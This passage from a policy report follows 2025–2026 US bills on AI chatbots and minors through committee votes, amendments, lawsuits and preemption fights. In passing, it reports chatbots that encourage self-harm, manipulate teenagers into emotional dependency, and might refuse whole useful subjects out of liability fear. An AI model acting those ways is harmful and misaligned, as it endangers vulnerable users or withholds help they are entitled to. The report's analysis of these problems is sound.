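Earlier cases are only partly encouraging for the mother. A family sued Netflix after a girl who had watched *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide, took her own life. They blamed the recommendation algorithm, but the court replied that "without the content, there would be no claim", Tone reports. A chatbot company would make the same argument about its replies, so the mother's lawyers would focus on features such as an automatic shut-off. But in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That verdict suggests juries can find that a design hurt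 someone even when the design delivers speech.

### How it would work with the CHAT and GUARD Acts

The AI LEAD Act would give families a right to sue, which the CHAT and GUARD Acts lack. Families could also use violations of those two bills, if enacted, in their lawsuits. The court would have to treat a product that broke an applicable safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce.

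Suppose Congress passed both the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act, and a companion app let in a 15-year-old without checking her age. Her parents could cite the GUARD Act violation instead of arguing over alternative designs, but they would still have to prove that the violation caused the harm. The company might also dispute whether the GUARD Act is a "covered product safety statute", a term the AI LEAD Act does not define.

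Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could count a company's compliance with a safety statute in its favor and still find the product defective. For example, a company could obtain a parent's consent exactly as the CHAT Act required and still lose a lawsuit over how its chatbot later interacted with the child.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

The bill covers much more than chatbots and children. It applies to software that uses almost any computational method to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include credit scoring, navigation apps and perhaps some spreadsheets. Harm includes physical, psychological, financial and reputational injury. The breadth is at least partly intentional, since Hawley said the bill was for parents "and any consumer". But it means a proposal prompted by teenagers' deaths would attract opposition from industries that have nothing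 to do with companion chatbots.

National Law Review reports complaints that the standards are too vague to guide developers and may stifle innovation. It adds that a defect "at the time of sale" may be hard to identify in a system that learns. The bill partly addresses the second problem by counting training data, testing and unexpected behaviors as part of a system's design. It does not specify which date counts as the time of sale for a chatbot that the company updates every few weeks.

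The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, states that the bill prescribes no particular steps and leaves companies free to innovate. That addresses the fear of rigid rules better than the complaint about vagueness. Bria AI, an AI company that supports the bill, said it could encourage good conduct by creating "clear, transparent standards for responsible development", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the text mostly leaves judges and juries to work out those standards.

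Tone worries that because companies can't review every reply in advance, they might respond to this kind of liability by stopping their chatbots from discussing whole subjects, including health questions that people find useful. The sponsors would presumably accept some of this caution, since the bill is meant to change how companies build chatbots.

The retroactive clause is harder to defend. National Law Review says it raises concerns about fairness and due process, because it could make companies liable for conduct that predates the law. The sponsors' summary does not mention the clause. The sponsors could argue that state law already required companies to take reasonable care, but when much of the harm occurred, it was in dispute whether strict liability applied to chatbots.

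The bill has no exemption for small developers, so they would face the same liability as OpenAI or Google with far less money for lawyers. According to the bill's findings, unpredictable liability is already a particular danger to small businesses, and a federal standard would make it more predictable. This argument is more convincing for small businesses that only use someone else's chatbot than for start-ups that build their own. A court would usually release a business that only uses a chatbot from the case. Some of the bill's supporters have a stake in more litigation, including the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which has helped bring many of the suits against OpenAI.

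## What happened to the bills in committee?

Of the three 2025 bills, only the GUARD Act got out of committee. The CHAT Act and the AI LEAD Act have no recorded action after their referrals in September 2025. The Commerce Committee took up a newer parental-consent bill from its chairman, Ted Cruz, instead of the CHAT Act. Jon Husted, who sponsored the CHAT Act, introduced a second version without the consent rule. As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law.

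### The GUARD Act's unanimous vote

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* gives the vote as 22–0. According to Duball, Josh Hawley told the committee that the bill was "very modest" and that he and his co-sponsors "could've gone a lot broader". Their original bill was broader and required age checks for nearly every chatbot.

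Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day. The Senate bill reached the calendar on May 11, and there is no record of a floor vote since.

A unanimous committee vote does not guarantee that a bill will become law. In 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, but the bill stalled in the House.

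The AI LEAD Act never got a markup, even though both of its sponsors, Hawley and Dick Durbin, sit on the same committee. Its breadth may be part of the reason, since a bill that would make almost any software maker easier to sue is unlikely to win a unanimous 22–0 vote. Durbin and Hawley kept working on the right to sue through narrower bills about the sexual exploitation of children online.

### Cruz's alternative

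A few days before the GUARD Act vote, Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) with John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California. It applies to public chatbots that can hold open-ended conversations and exempts those with a narrow purpose, such as customer service. It would therefore cover ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion.

Under the CHATBOT Act, children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account" run by a parent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). For teenagers, the company would have to notify a parent, get verifiable parental consent and offer a family account. The bill would also limit manipulative design features and ban targeted advertising to minors. In the committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, the sponsors complain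 that some companies have used rewards and notifications to keep adolescents talking. They list the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute among the bill's supporters.

OpenAI also approved of the CHATBOT Act, which did not help the bill with bereaved families. In an April letter backing the GUARD Act, the families and hundreds of other signatories criticized proposals built on "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support", though they did not name the CHATBOT Act, Axios reports. The industry was divided, and by August a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposed the CHATBOT Act.

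The families' stronger objection to Cruz's bill, the CHATBOT Act, is that it would let a minor keep using a companion chatbot as long as a parent agreed. But for a teenager confiding in ChatGPT, it might do more than the GUARD Act, which the families prefer, because it would require a parent's consent and offer that parent a way to read the conversations. The GUARD Act's disclosure rules and criminal penalties would also cover ChatGPT, but its age checks and ban would apply only if ChatGPT behaved enough like a companion.

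EFF objects to that access. In a July 31 critique, it points out that the family account must give parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" and tools to analyze them "at scale". The account must also alert parents if a teenager tries to get around the controls. EFF argues that such an archive would attract hackers and people suing the family, and that the bill does nothing about those risks. Companies already choose to keep many of these conversations, as the chat logs in the lawsuits show, but the bill would legally require them to do so.

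EFF also doubts the bill's assurance that it does not require age verification. A company would have duties whenever it had reason to believe that a user was a minor, so a cautious company would check every user's age. Parents of teenagers could decline the family account, but they would still have to go through the consent process, and companies would need a way to confirm that they were the parents, which was also a problem with the CHAT Act.

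### The August markup

Cruz put five bills on children's online safety on the agenda for August 5, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026). Neither version of the CHAT Act was among them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records that four advanced by voice vote, each with a substitute, meaning an amendment that replaces the bill's whole text:

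- the CHATBOT Act, with two further amendments from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat
- the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199), from Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat
- the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act (S. 5171), which orders a study of AI toys and a plan from two federal agencies
- KOSA (S. 1748)

The fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would make pornography sites verify users' ages. The committee voted 15–13 for it, but too few senators were present for the vote to count, so the committee has to vote again.

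At the markup, Cruz described a CHATBOT Act with some safety duties alongside the parental controls. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal ideation, and put teenagers' accounts on the most protective design settings by default. If a minor seemed suicidal, the company would have to refer them to crisis resources, but it would have to notify a parent only if the minor was connected to a family account. The original CHAT Act would have alerted every parent. Cruz's version leaves that choice to families, so a parent who consented but never opened a family account would not be alerted.

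As introduced in March, Markey's bill would ban manipulative features that maximize engagement, advertising to minors in chatbots, and the use of minors' personal data to train models or build profiles of them, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that endorsed it. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the text of Markey's substitute, explains the concern in its findings: teenagers are telling chatbots intimate details about their lives and becoming deeply attached to them.

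The committee weakened the bill before approving it. The original required the FTC to limit how long a chatbot could use a minor's personal data to shape its replies. The substitute removed that power and set a default limit of 30 days, which a parent can extend, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Markey fought off an attempt to remove the cap. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz argued a longer memory makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. That is a fair point about language tutoring, but it is much weaker when the chatbot is storing what a 14-year-old said in a moment of distress.

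The committee also removed the bill's private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), so the bill would no longer let families sue. The AI LEAD Act, another possible way for families to sue, was still in the Judiciary Committee.

Curtis and Schiff also unveiled their own bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), in June. It would require risk assessments before companies offer chatbots to children, require annual independent audits, and ban mimicking human emotions to foster dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill went to the Commerce Committee but was not on the August agenda.

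### The CHAT Act 2.0

Husted introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) with Kim on July 30, six days before the markup. The new bill no longer required a parent to consent before a minor used a companion chatbot. The company would need only a parent's contact details, which the minor could supply, and would have to turn on controls that let the parent monitor and limit use.

In place of the consent rule, the bill sorts chatbots into three tiers.

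| | Tier I: education | Tier II: companionship | Tier III: therapy and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minors' access** | With a parent's contact details | With a parent's contact details | Only under a licensed medical or mental health professional |
| **Reminder that it is not human** | At the start and every 3 hours | At the start and every 60 minutes | At the start and every 60 minutes |
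| **Reminder to take a break** | None | Every 90 minutes | Every 60 minutes |
| **Memory of earlier chats with a minor** | No special limit | None, except what compliance requires | No special limit |

Senator Kim's office, in *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026), promises "use limits", but the bill does not limit how long anyone can use a chatbot. It requires the chatbot to suggest a break in a popup that the user can dismiss. Kim's office also lists risk assessments before release, but the bill does not require them.

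In every tier, companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be a licensed medical or mental health professional, creating emotional dependency, or having sexually explicit conversations or simulated romances with minors. This duty and the memory ban bring Husted closer to Hawley's position than he was in 2025. A 15-year-old could still have a companion chatbot, but it could not flirt with her, encourage her to depend on it or remember what she told it yesterday, so it would lack much of what companion apps sell.

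The bill also has new data rules. Companies could not use minors' conversations or inferred emotional state to target advertising at them, and would need verifiable parental consent to sell or share minors' data. Minors could delete their chat history. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, but families still could not sue under it.

Several of the changes address criticism of the first bill. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, had warned that users might have to show government ID to use Duolingo's language tutor, get music suggestions from Alexa or talk to a video game character. The new definition excludes customer-service bots, voice assistants that don't build relationships, and game characters that can discuss only the game. But the bill now expressly covers educational chatbots, including Duolingo's tutor.

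The new CHAT Act might not require anyone's ID. The first version would have required companies to get evidence of age beyond a birth date and to freeze existing accounts until they had it. Under the new version, companies would ask people opening an account for "an age assurance that includes the age and date of birth", but the bill doesn't define age assurance. A company could argue that typing in a birth date is enough. That would remove most of the privacy objection, but a 15-year-old could get past the rules by claiming to be 18.

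The same trade-off applies to proof of parenthood. Companies would no longer need to verify who a user's parents are before giving her access, so they would not need the intrusive documents that critics feared. But a teenager could enter a friend's phone number, and an alert about her suicidal thoughts would then go to the friend.

Husted and Kim's bill leaves the argument over those alerts unresolved. Its definition of suicidal ideation is as broad as the first bill's, and it still makes no exception for children who are afraid of their parents. Companies would have to notify parents "without unreasonable delay"; the first bill required them to do so immediately. Chatbots in the companionship and therapy tiers would have to refer suicidal minors to the 988 crisis line, and could not provide crisis counseling or try to calm them down.

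The bill probably still doesn't cover ChatGPT. A chatbot counts as a companion only if its primary purpose is education or simulated personal interaction, and OpenAI can deny that either is ChatGPT's primary purpose. The tiers depend partly on how people reasonably use a chatbot, but they apply only to chatbots that meet this definition.

Some products are also hard to place in the tiers. A tutor belongs in Tier I only if it is incapable of offering companionship, which is hard to guarantee for anything that runs on a large language model. A tutor that is capable of it, but that nobody markets or uses as a companion, might fit no tier and face only the general rules. A companion app whose users talk to it about their depression could fall into Tier III, which is closed to unsupervised minors.

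### The House package

On June 29, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act (H.R. 7757), which combines more than a dozen measures, by 267–117. Its chatbot rules are much lighter than those in the Senate bills. With minors, a chatbot must disclose that it is not a person, provide crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours, and it must not claim to be a licensed professional (Bernard, 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). Companies also need policies on threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and drugs and gambling.

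The package does not ban AI companions or include a consent rule for chatbots, and it defines a minor as someone under 17. Its definition of a chatbot covers general-purpose products, so no one has to decide which ones count as companions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *KIDS Act* (2026) would also require the National Institutes of Health to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, including loneliness, social skills and suicidal ideation. The senators lacked this kind of long-term research in 2025. The report would be due four years after enactment, so the researchers would have to start almost immediately.

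Senators objected mainly to how the package handles social media. The House version of KOSA leaves out the "duty of care", the requirement that platforms take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harm to minors. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads the Senate version, called the House's work "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. The dispute also affects the chatbot provisions, even though they are among the less contentious parts of the package.

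### Preemption

One of two current arguments about preemption concerns the KIDS Act itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, said the bill's preemption language would have blocked the landmark California cases against social media companies, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Her claim is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), which finds that the bill overrides state laws only where they conflict with it. The bill also expressly preserves state product liability law and any state law that protects minors better.

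The other argument is over a deal that the White House and Blackburn have been working on, in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the White House would support KOSA and age verification, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Child-safety groups dislike the deal, and White House officials disagree about how much state law to override. The KIDS Act leaves the subject out, though Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reported that Senate Republicans were expected to take it up.

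The deal could affect chatbots more than any single bill would. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, more than ten states have laws on AI chatbots, most of which start to take effect in 2027. A broad override could replace some of those protections with weaker federal ones.

### The end of the session

After the August markup, Cruz said he would seek votes on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported that the two chambers planned to start work on compromise language in the fall. But in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. That month, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed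 congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems, not on the GUARD Act.

That left the annual defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress treats it as must-pass. In June, Durbin and Charles Grassley, the Judiciary chairman, filed amendments on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. By mid-November, a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill included a measure by Hawley and Durbin, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. It has the same two sponsors as the AI LEAD Act and also concerns lawsuits, but would not make AI developers liable for defective chatbots.

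On November 16, Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill, which would stop companies from using their terms of service to force cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. The AI LEAD Act has a similar provision, so part of it could now pass separately. Because the session ends on January 3, 2027, passage will probably have to wait for the next Congress.

Durbin is retiring in January, so Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act but would need a new Democratic partner. Husted had to defend his seat in November against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator, according to CBS News' *Ohio Senate race set between Jon Husted, Sherrod Brown*. Even if Husted loses, Kim could reintroduce the CHAT Act 2.0, because his term runs until 2031.
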